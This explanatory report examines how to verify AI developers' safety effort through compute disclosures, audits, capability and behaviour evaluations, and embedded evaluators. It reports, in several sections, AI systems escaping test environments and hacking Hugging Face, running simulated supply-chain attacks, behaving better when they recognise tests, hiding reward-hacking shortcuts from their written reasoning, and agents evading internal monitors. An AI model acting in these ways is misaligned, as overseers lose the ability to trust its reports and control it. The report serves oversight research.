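Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12%, which press reports explain in different ways. IT之家 describes it as the safety share within research that relies on AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, which would not measure safety work. Governments comparing two companies' disclosures could easily misread the figures in the same way unless the companies used common definitions.

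A single week is also a short period for measuring safety's share of compute. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units every week and capability researchers use 94. If a capability training run that uses 40 of those 94 units ends and nothing replaces it immediately, safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, though nobody has done more safety work. A company that chose its own reporting week could pick one just after a large training run ended.

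Anthropic warns against treating the share as a measure of its whole safety effort, since safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model. A researcher might spend a month looking for flaws in a safety plan and use almost no compute. The company calls its metrics prototypes and says comparing laboratories would require shared methods and independent checks. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company, and expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down.

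### Why OpenAI's 20% can't be ranked against Anthropic's 6%

A month before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20% to the compute used for that work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company had tightened its precautions after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The 20% figure covers only OpenAI's riskiest work, so it does not show that OpenAI spent three times as much on safety as Anthropic.

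| Figure | What it counts | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% | Compute promised for research on controlling superhuman AI | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| OpenAI, August 2026: 20% | Monitoring of risky work | Compute cost of the work monitored |
| Anthropic, September 2026: 6% | Safety research, without mixed work or safety classifiers | Research compute in one week |

Suppose OpenAI used 100 units of compute for research. The monitoring system would need 2 more units if it covered work that used 10 of those units, and 12 more if it covered work that used 60. Without knowing how much work the system covers, nobody can say whether it uses more or less than 6% of research compute. Even with that information, the comparison would be between monitoring at one company and research at the other.

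A lower figure could also reflect more efficient monitoring. If OpenAI's engineers learned to monitor the same work equally well with half the compute, the overhead would fall to 10%.

Some costly precautions don't appear in either company's percentage. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. These delays were safety effort, and they probably cost the company more than many research projects. But a paused training run uses no compute, so an accountant would record the chips as idle or credit them to whatever work took the run's place.

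### Logging, classifying, disclosing and auditing

Common definitions and regular reports could solve part of this problem. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed plan for such reports in November 2026. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call them verified compute allocation disclosures and describe four steps:

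1. The company logs everything its chips do. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, which chips it used and when, its code and data, and any AI agents that started it or that it started. For a customer's request, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on the result.
2. The company classifies each job as capability work or not, using both AI and human reviewers. It also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
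3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

Before adding up the hours, the company has to convert different chips to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. The conversion rates can change the result. Suppose a company uses 100 new chips for capability research and 100 H100s to serve customers. Capability research takes 67% of the compute if each new chip counts as two H100s, but 60% if each counts as 1.5. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the rates.

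They also want each report to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in this category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one capability project about 96% of the time. Readers would still have to recognise it as capability work from the company's description.

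Companies would first publish the reports as part of the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another channel with stronger penalties for false statements. Dean and Larsen think chief executives and boards would then check their figures more carefully, because they wouldn't want to sign something false.

Lifland (2026) divides the audit into two tasks in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Auditors must check that the compute they can see is divided as the company reported, and that the company has no compute they can't see. A state checking a rival's data centres would have the same two problems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* already provides some public evidence for the second task by estimating the total compute used by five leading developers. A large gap between such an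 estimate and a company's logs would be a reason to investigate.

A company might also do its research on somebody else's computers. For example, it could buy access to a rival's model and have that model write and test new training methods. The rival would correctly record this as serving a customer. Dean and Larsen consider outside compute and misclassified work especially worrying because either could distort the figures without anyone lying outright. They suggest that companies state in each report that they are doing neither.

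### How large an error the audit could leave

In a blog version of the same proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) compare an example company today with one that has moved most of its compute away from capability research. The second column assumes that the categories add up to 100%.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
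| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capability work, and their combined share falls from 66% to 20%. Research with little effect on capability is mainly safety research, though it could include some work on products. In the first column, it uses 4% of all compute and about 6% of research compute, the same as Anthropic's July figure.

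Dean and Larsen acknowledge that determined companies could evade a basic version of their system. With additional auditing measures, they think the error could be limited to about 6% even for those companies. Since the reports divide up a company's total compute, this most naturally means 6% of that total, which is more than the 4% that the example company uses for research other than capability work. A company that reported 4% might therefore have done no safety research. If the error is instead 6% of capability compute, it is 0.06 × 66, or about 4 percentage points, which is still as large as the share for safety research.

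The same six-point error matters much less for a limit on capability work. A company that reported a fall from 66% to 20% might have fallen only to 26%, which would still be a large cut. A tighter limit would leave relatively more room for cheating. If the limit were 15%, a company could use 21% undetected, which is two fifths more compute than allowed. Audits of this quality could therefore support an agreement to cut capability research by more than half, but not one that required companies to raise their safety share from 4% to 6%.

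### Limiting capability work

An agreement to limit capability research needs to define it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the compute used for the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still have that effect if companies change or relabel their work to avoid it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project.

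A rule that counted everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower rule because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety, and because they think giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information more widely. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they would allow fewer exemptions, perhaps by counting narrow safety projects as capability work too.

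They prefer to count too much work as capability work rather than too little. If an auditor wrongly counts a harmless project as capability work, the company loses compute it could have used for something harmless. If the auditor wrongly exempts a capability project, the limit fails to slow AI down. Their approach gives little weight to projects that need little compute, which is reasonable for an accounting rule, although a small experiment could occasionally lead to an important new algorithm.

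Limiting capability work has another advantage over requiring a minimum amount of safety work. A company could meet a minimum by running a huge, pointless experiment and calling it safety research. If the rule limited capability work instead, that experiment would waste the company's money without helping it get around the limit. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly suggested encouraging work that nobody can measure by restricting the activities that compete with it.

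But a limit doesn't guarantee that any of the freed compute goes to safety. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share for customer use rises by 31 percentage points, while the share for research with little effect on capability rises by only 7. A company that gave all 38 points to customers would also comply with the limit. Even then, the limit would reduce the danger if slower progress gave researchers, including those at universities and in government, more time to find solutions.

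### Work that serves both ends

Training a model to follow instructions is the best-known example of work that improves both safety and capability. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of its GPT-3 model on people's judgements of which answers were better. These models followed instructions more reliably and produced fewer harmful answers when asked to be respectful. They were also much more useful, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

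Suppose a company uses 6 units of research compute for work that only improves safety, 30 for work that improves both safety and capabilities, and 64 for pure capability research. If it leaves out the mixed work, as Anthropic does, its safety share is 6%. If it includes all of it, the share is 36%. Gan mentions a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. The company would meet that target under the second definition but not the first.

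Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability work, whatever it does for safety. This prevents companies from relabelling capability work as safety work, but under a tight limit, a mixed project would have to compete for compute with pure capability research. A company might drop the mixed project first if it promised a smaller commercial gain, even though it did more for safety. Instruction training would probably survive because customers want models that do what they ask, but research on whether a model reports its mistakes honestly might be cut if it also improved the model's coding.

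Splitting each project into a safety part and a capability part would avoid this in principle, but nobody has a reliable way to do it. The value of a safety project may depend on discoveries that come years later. Westover and Sheffield don't attempt such a split, and accept that no classification will identify everything that ends up making AI more capable.

### How much research compute matters

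A limit on research compute will slow AI only if compute is important to progress. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. In response, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that compute is important to progress.

Tadepalli uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, for progress in AI software:

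progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour includes the work of both people and AI. If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive, they have four times as many ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them four times as much compute. Progress would then speed up by a factor of 4, compared with 4^0.55, or about 2.1, if compute stayed the same.

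On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. Applying the same division to METR's 80% would attribute about 44% of the acceleration to AI and about 36% to additional compute. The split depends on how easily a company can get more research compute. If chips are scarce, or the company has to take them from paying customers, it will add fewer, and AI's share will be larger. One could also attribute the whole increase to AI, since the company bought the extra compute to use AI's ideas.

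This last disagreement doesn't affect the case for a limit. Denying a company more compute would reduce the speed-up from 4 to about 2.1 in this example, whatever the company's reason for wanting it. Progress would still be faster than before AI began to help.

A limit on capability work set as a share of compute would also weaken as the company grew. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute cuts its capability work from 66 units to 15 to meet a 15% limit, then triples its total compute every year. After about 16 months, 15% of the total would be 66 units, as much as the company used before the limit. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, by contrast, was a fixed amount, so it would have become a smaller share of the company's compute over time. A limit on capability work in chip-hours would not rise as the company grew, though companies would probably resist it more strongly.

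Larsen and Dean don't expect the limit to work for long. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, by about a year. They think the delay probably wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable.

### Who should give up the compute

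More compute for safety has to come from capability research or from customers. Gan's model compares these two sources by how much taking compute from each would reduce the risk of catastrophe for the same loss of services to customers.

The model covers the 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in every field. A company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. The speed of capability research depends on the square root of its compute. If the company halves capability research's share, AI reaches the final stage after about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only four months because the company has more compute by then.

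Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. If s is the safety share in per cent, safety knowledge S grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/5)),

and the danger at any moment is e^(−S) times what it would be without that knowledge. The first ½ is there because Gan assumes that half of the company's initial learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use.

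In the main case, a regulator lets customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. If customers bear the whole loss and the shares stay constant, their share of compute falls to 35.2% and the safety share rises to about 14.8%. Although this nearly triples the safety share, safety knowledge grows only about 36% faster. After 18 months, danger is 88% lower than it would be without any safety knowledge, compared with 79% lower at the original share. The change in the share therefore greatly overstates the difference in results, even though the model assumes that compute produces safety.

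Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project. If the company does more of the safety research early, the chance falls to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Early work is better because the knowledge protects against more of the danger still to come, and because compute is worth more to customers later, when models are better. A fixed yearly quota would therefore not be ideal. An inspector who checked only the last few months' safety share might also mistake a company that did its safety work early for a free-rider.

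Whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or capability research depends on what happens at the end of the 18 months. Gan assumes that capability research then stops, which frees its compute. If customers can immediately use all of that compute, their share jumps from 45% to 95%. Taking compute from capability research would delay this gain, so the compute for extra safety work should come from customers. If customers can't use the freed compute, they lose little from a delay, and some should come from capability research as well. In the main case, the answer changes when the customers' share after completion is 63.5%.

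The choice also depends on how compute is already divided. If research uses more than about 64% of it, taking some of that compute away causes less delay, and capability research is the better source even if customers could use everything it frees. In the accounts Gan cites, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which supports taking compute from capability research at a company like Anthropic.

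Larsen and Dean go further and give some of that compute to customers as well as to safety research, because they want to slow AI down, whereas Gan's regulator treats delay mainly as harmful to customers. As a rough check on Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay, Gan's formula implies that cutting the capability share from 66% to 15% in the 18-month scenario would delay the final stage by about nine months. This isn't strong independent support, because Gan took the length of the scenario from the AI Futures Project.

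The two sources of compute also give companies different reasons to break an agreement with their competitors. A company that takes compute from customers loses revenue but reaches each new level of capability on schedule, while one that takes it from research falls behind any rival that doesn't. Gan's model has only one company and represents its rivals by a rule that no stage may arrive more than 12 months late.

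The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends once AI outperforms all human experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control then helps keep its successors safe. Many people who worry about advanced AI would expect the greatest danger to begin at about that point. Gan tests a version in which some danger continues and finds that this hardly changes who should bear the burden. The continuing danger could still greatly change the chance of catastrophe.

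Gan also assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce the division of compute, and that the company has no aims of its own. With an audit error of 6 percentage points, a company that spent 5% of its compute on safety could report as much as 11%. An auditor could tell this company apart from one that spent 14.8%, but not from one that spent 10%.

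## Evaluation results as a measure of risk reduction

A developer that uses more compute for safety research may not end up with a safer model. Evaluations test the model, so they could in principle show what the effort achieved, and states could promise evaluation results instead of inputs such as compute. But most results depend on many things besides safety effort, and a developer can improve some of them without reducing the danger.

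### Three kinds of test

A capability test shows what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models with their safeguards switched off can take over a simulated company network.

A behaviour test shows what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that OpenAI's model carried out these attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of a set of AISI simulations. The model created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

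A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model hold. Testers might try to trick a model into helping with a chemical weapon and count how often the model or its filters stop them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section for each of the three kinds of test.

| Test | What a treaty partner learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How much harm the model could do if someone stole or misused it | What precautions the developer has taken |
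| Behaviour | How often the model misbehaves in the situations tested | How often it would meet such situations in real use |
| Safeguards | Whether the attacks that testers tried get through | Whether other attacks would |

Behaviour rates are hard to compare because they depend on which situations testers choose. If testers doubled the number of simulations by adding ones in which GPT-6 Astra never attacked, its attack rate would fall from 29.2% to 14.6%, even though the model had not changed.

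A safeguard test in which every attack fails is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If 300 attempts to get past a filter all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about ten times.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of capability is the 50% time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which a model should succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and worked out how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer.

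| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

The two middle figures come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the last comes from METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The 2025 estimate was a doubling every seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year.

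A model with a time horizon of 27 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks of that length, may still succeed at longer ones. If its odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, they are four to one at about 7 hours and one to ten at 270 hours. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts at a 270-hour task would then have about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once.

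### Why capability is getting harder to measure

Measuring how long people take to complete a task costs more when the task is longer. Having two experts attempt each of 100 tasks of 27 hours would take 5,400 hours and cost about $1.1 million at $200 an hour. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that were longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest.

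By March, models were solving so many of the tasks that METR could hardly tell the best models apart. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. If a treaty had banned models with time horizons above 24 hours, nobody could have determined whether Opus 4.6 complied.

METR's new, harder tasks help, but their human completion times also contain errors. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's earlier results under different assumptions about these errors. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace. The trend is therefore good evidence that AI is advancing quickly, but a particular model's horizon is too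 uncertain to be a good basis for a legal limit.

Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. Test scores may still put models in roughly the right order, but a state couldn't promise to cut capability by 10% as it can with emissions.

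The largest uncertainty concerns work that nobody can grade automatically. METR also asked models to design new evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and that the models scored arguments worse than people did. Performance on real projects may lag too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at an 80% success rate, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

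Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolated from another index, so the ratios are rough. The gap is probably smaller for some of the most dangerous work. An attacker can tell at once whether a password works or a program has crashed, so hacking resembles the tasks on which models do best.

### A capability score measures the hazard

Even a perfect capability test would be a poor measure of safety effort. In the example below, an attacker makes one attempt with a model's help, and the developer's safeguards either block the request or allow it.

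| | Chance of success without safeguards | Chance that safeguards let the request through | Chance of success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| New model, same safeguards | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| New model, better safeguards | 80% | 0.2% | 0.16% |

A capability test would give both versions of the new model the same score, although one is five times as dangerous as the other. The version with better safeguards is safer than the old model, despite being twice as capable. A treaty that rewarded low capability scores would rank it below the old model.

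Capability tests are more useful when a developer has promised restraint, because a high score is then evidence that it broke the promise. A low score is weaker evidence that the developer kept it, because the developer may have a better model that it hasn't submitted, or the testers may have missed what the model can do.

### How results depend on the tester

Testers can miss an ability by stopping too early. In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, and the older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, but GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half of its runs if AISI had stopped each one after 24 hours.

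The same models could therefore look safe or dangerous depending on the testers' patience, budget and skill. AISI had earlier found that models get further in simulated attacks when they can use more tokens, which supports this point. If an agreement penalised dangerous abilities, a developer that tested its own models would have a reason to test them badly. It could then report truthfully that they had failed at the dangerous tasks.

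Outside testers avoid this conflict of interest, but they still depend on the developer for information. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. A rival government would have less reason to accept such answers. (Who runs the tests, and with what access, matters as much as the tests themselves.)

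Tests also become too easy as models improve. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected it to last much longer.

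Once a model solves a test every time, the test gives only a lower limit on its ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs suggest a success rate of at least 78% on this network, but they don't show how much harder a network would have to be to stop it. Testers then need a new test, and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, will be the same amount in 2035 as it was in 1990, so governments can set targets decades ahead.

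### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked them to estimate how likely each was to come from a test rather than real use. Across random pairs of one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher estimate 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Models have improved greatly since then, so they are probably better at this now.

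A safety measure can look more effective than it is if models recognize that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, published an experiment in which they trained models to reason about rules against deception before acting. In tests, OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules or withheld information in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% after it. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more or less convinced of this, it misbehaved less when it thought it was in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

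Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, it misbehaves in 2% of all tests. If its successor recognises 96%, the measured rate falls to 0.4%, although the successor misbehaves just as often in real use. A treaty partner who saw only the test results would credit the developer with cutting misbehaviour by 80%.

The same problem could affect capability tests if a model did worse than it could because it expected a good result to have unwelcome consequences. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this possibility. In METR's tests of GPT-5, an AI reviewer read the model's written reasoning for signs of such underperformance. METR concluded that underperformance was unlikely, though the reviewer found many cases of cheating.

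Testers can make their tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real tasks. They can also read the model's reasoning, as METR did, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed such signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it misbehaved more in some tests. These methods need the developer's cooperation. Reading the reasoning works only while the model writes down what it is really doing, and training can make it stop doing so.

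### How a penalty hid the shortcuts

In October 2026 Google described a training run that went wrong in this way. Models in training sometimes earn a reward by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. A model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Google's engineers penalised shortcuts, but they accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

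*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%. Over the same training run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The figures below show what this could mean for every 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, assuming the model took every shortcut it discussed.

| | Before | After | Change |
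|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed openly | 888 | 346 | −61% |
| Taken without mention | 112 | 198 | +77% |
| Total | 1,000 | 544 | −46% |

On this assumption, the model did take fewer shortcuts, but an inspector who counted only the ones it discussed openly would overstate the improvement and miss the rise in hidden ones. If the model also used to discuss shortcuts that it then decided against, the true improvement could be even smaller, or there might be none. The fall in discussed shortcuts doesn't show how much the model improved, because the penalty changed what the model wrote as well as what it did.

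Researchers at OpenAI had deliberately produced a similar effect in 2025. When they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Google's case is more worrying for a treaty because it happened by accident, at a company that knew about the danger and avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

Goodhart's law predicts this kind of failure. The penalty made the count of shortcuts less accurate and the model's reasoning less useful for detecting other problems. An agreement that rewarded developers for few signs of misbehaviour would encourage them to train those signs away. They might do so without meaning to, by choosing the version of a model that scored best. Inspectors could reduce the danger by keeping some tests secret and by checking whether developers had used the model's reasoning in training.

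### Safetywashing

Some safety scores improve for an even simpler reason, which is that the model became more capable. Ren and colleagues showed this in 2024 in *Safetywashing*. They took dozens of language models and proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.
2. They combined these into one capability score, weighted to capture as much as possible of the difference between models.
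3. They calculated the correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the two put the models in the same order, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that the orders are opposite.

Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. A developer could therefore report progress on truthfulness just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". Their use of the word differs slightly from Grey and Segerie's, because the developer may sincerely believe it has made the model safer.

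Scores on other benchmarks got worse as models became more capable. One benchmark measured knowledge useful for making weapons, and counted less knowledge as safer. Its scores had a correlation with capability close to −0.9, so a developer that did nothing about the problem would see its results deteriorate as its models improved. The correlation also depended on the formula used. Of two common measures of whether models were confident only when they were right, one had a correlation with capability above 0.9 and the other only about 0.2.

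A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since customers benefit from a model that makes fewer factual errors, whatever the reason. But it can't show whether a state is free-riding. A government that promised a ten-point rise on TruthfulQA could have kept its promise by letting its companies carry on as usual.

One remedy is to compare each model with others of similar capability. If such models typically score 70 on a safety test and one scores 78, the extra 8 points are better evidence of effort than the score of 78. But this shows only which developers are doing more than others. If every developer cut its safety work at the same time, the typical score would fall and the comparison would not reveal the cuts.

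Researchers have since designed tests that better separate safety from capability. In 2025 Ren and another group of colleagues published the MASK benchmark, which distinguishes lies from mistakes. Evaluators first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then give it a reason to lie, such as writing on behalf of a company with something to hide. The model counts as dishonest only if it contradicts its earlier answer. Larger models were more accurate on these questions but no more honest.

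A low correlation between safety scores and capability in 2024 or 2025 may not last. If more capable models detect more often that they are being tested, their scores for honesty and other good behaviour could start to rise with capability even if their behaviour outside tests doesn't improve. Evaluators would have to repeat Ren and colleagues' check for each new generation of models.

### Using evaluations as a trigger

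The case for using evaluations to trigger what a developer has to do next is much stronger than the case for using them to grade its effort. Christoph's permit scheme uses them as grades, because every improvement in a developer's results can lower its bill. A trigger needs only one judgement, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network without help.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows how such a finding can inform a decision. Zero Energy is a network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps without deliberately including a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

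AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached "Critical", the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as after release. Based on the results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences now.

Nobody defended the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. A fair score would have to correct for these limitations, but decisions based on the results don't depend on exact corrections. A company deciding whether to strengthen its defences needs to know that such attacks have become cheap, and would make the same choice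 if the true cost were $500.

Repeated runs make a trigger sensitive. Suppose a single success in 12 runs triggers extra duties. A model with a 20% chance of success per run would trigger them about 93% of the time, and one with a 1% chance about 11% of the time. In the repeated game, false alarms were harmful because they ended cooperation. Here a false alarm makes a developer add safeguards it may not need, which is usually a much smaller loss.

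Developers would still have a reason to keep their results just below the trigger. The agreement could give outsiders the right to run the test, and could impose the duties whenever the result was unclear. It could also impose them on every model above a compute threshold until the developer showed that the model lacked the dangerous ability. Regulators would have to replace the test as it stopped working, but a new test would only need to identify dangerous models, not produce results comparable with the old ones.

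Like a compute threshold, a trigger determines who has duties but not how well they carry them out. Safeguard tests can help measure how well they do so, because failures are easier to interpret than successes. If an agreement requires every model on sale to refuse to help with nerve agents, and testers find a way to get that help from one, anyone with access to the model can repeat the attack and confirm the failure.

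One failure doesn't prove that the developer was careless, since even good safeguards have undiscovered flaws. The developer's response is more informative. Testers could report the flaw privately, wait 30 days and try variations on the attack, so that blocking only the wording they had reported would not be enough. If the developer repeatedly left serious flaws open, its treaty partners would have fairly good evidence of low effort. These tests would not cover dangers for which testers hadn't thought of an attack, or models that the developer kept for its own use.

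## Judging effort by inspection: embedded evaluators and public scorecards

Tests of a finished model can't show whether its developer ignored warnings during training or left its own AI agents unwatched. People inside the company can often find out. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. These assessors produce a reasoned judgement about risk, which may include numbers but can't be reduced to a single number.

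### What evaluators can find inside a company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing final versions of models could not have caught the problem behind July's break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, for example whether its monitoring covers every use.

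An exercise at OpenAI supports this argument. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also learned that when they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. This gap would not have shown up in the company's compute figures or its models' test scores. OpenAI has since said that it monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

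### Anthropic's terms

When Amodei called for a joint slowdown in September 2026, he also promised embedded evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic and urged other developers to offer the same. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step in making any slowdown promise verifiable.

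Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six members have company equipment, a workspace, and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. METR may then disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the removed information.

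The earlier terms were stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication. Anthropic removed nothing from this review, but when a company has a veto, readers can't tell whether the published reviews are typical or just the ones it was willing to release.

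### OpenAI's four assessors and the White House Accord

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised "employee level" access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The comparison below covers two of these agreements and METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Length | What it examines |
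|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Risks from the company's models and how it develops them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, with six people | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |

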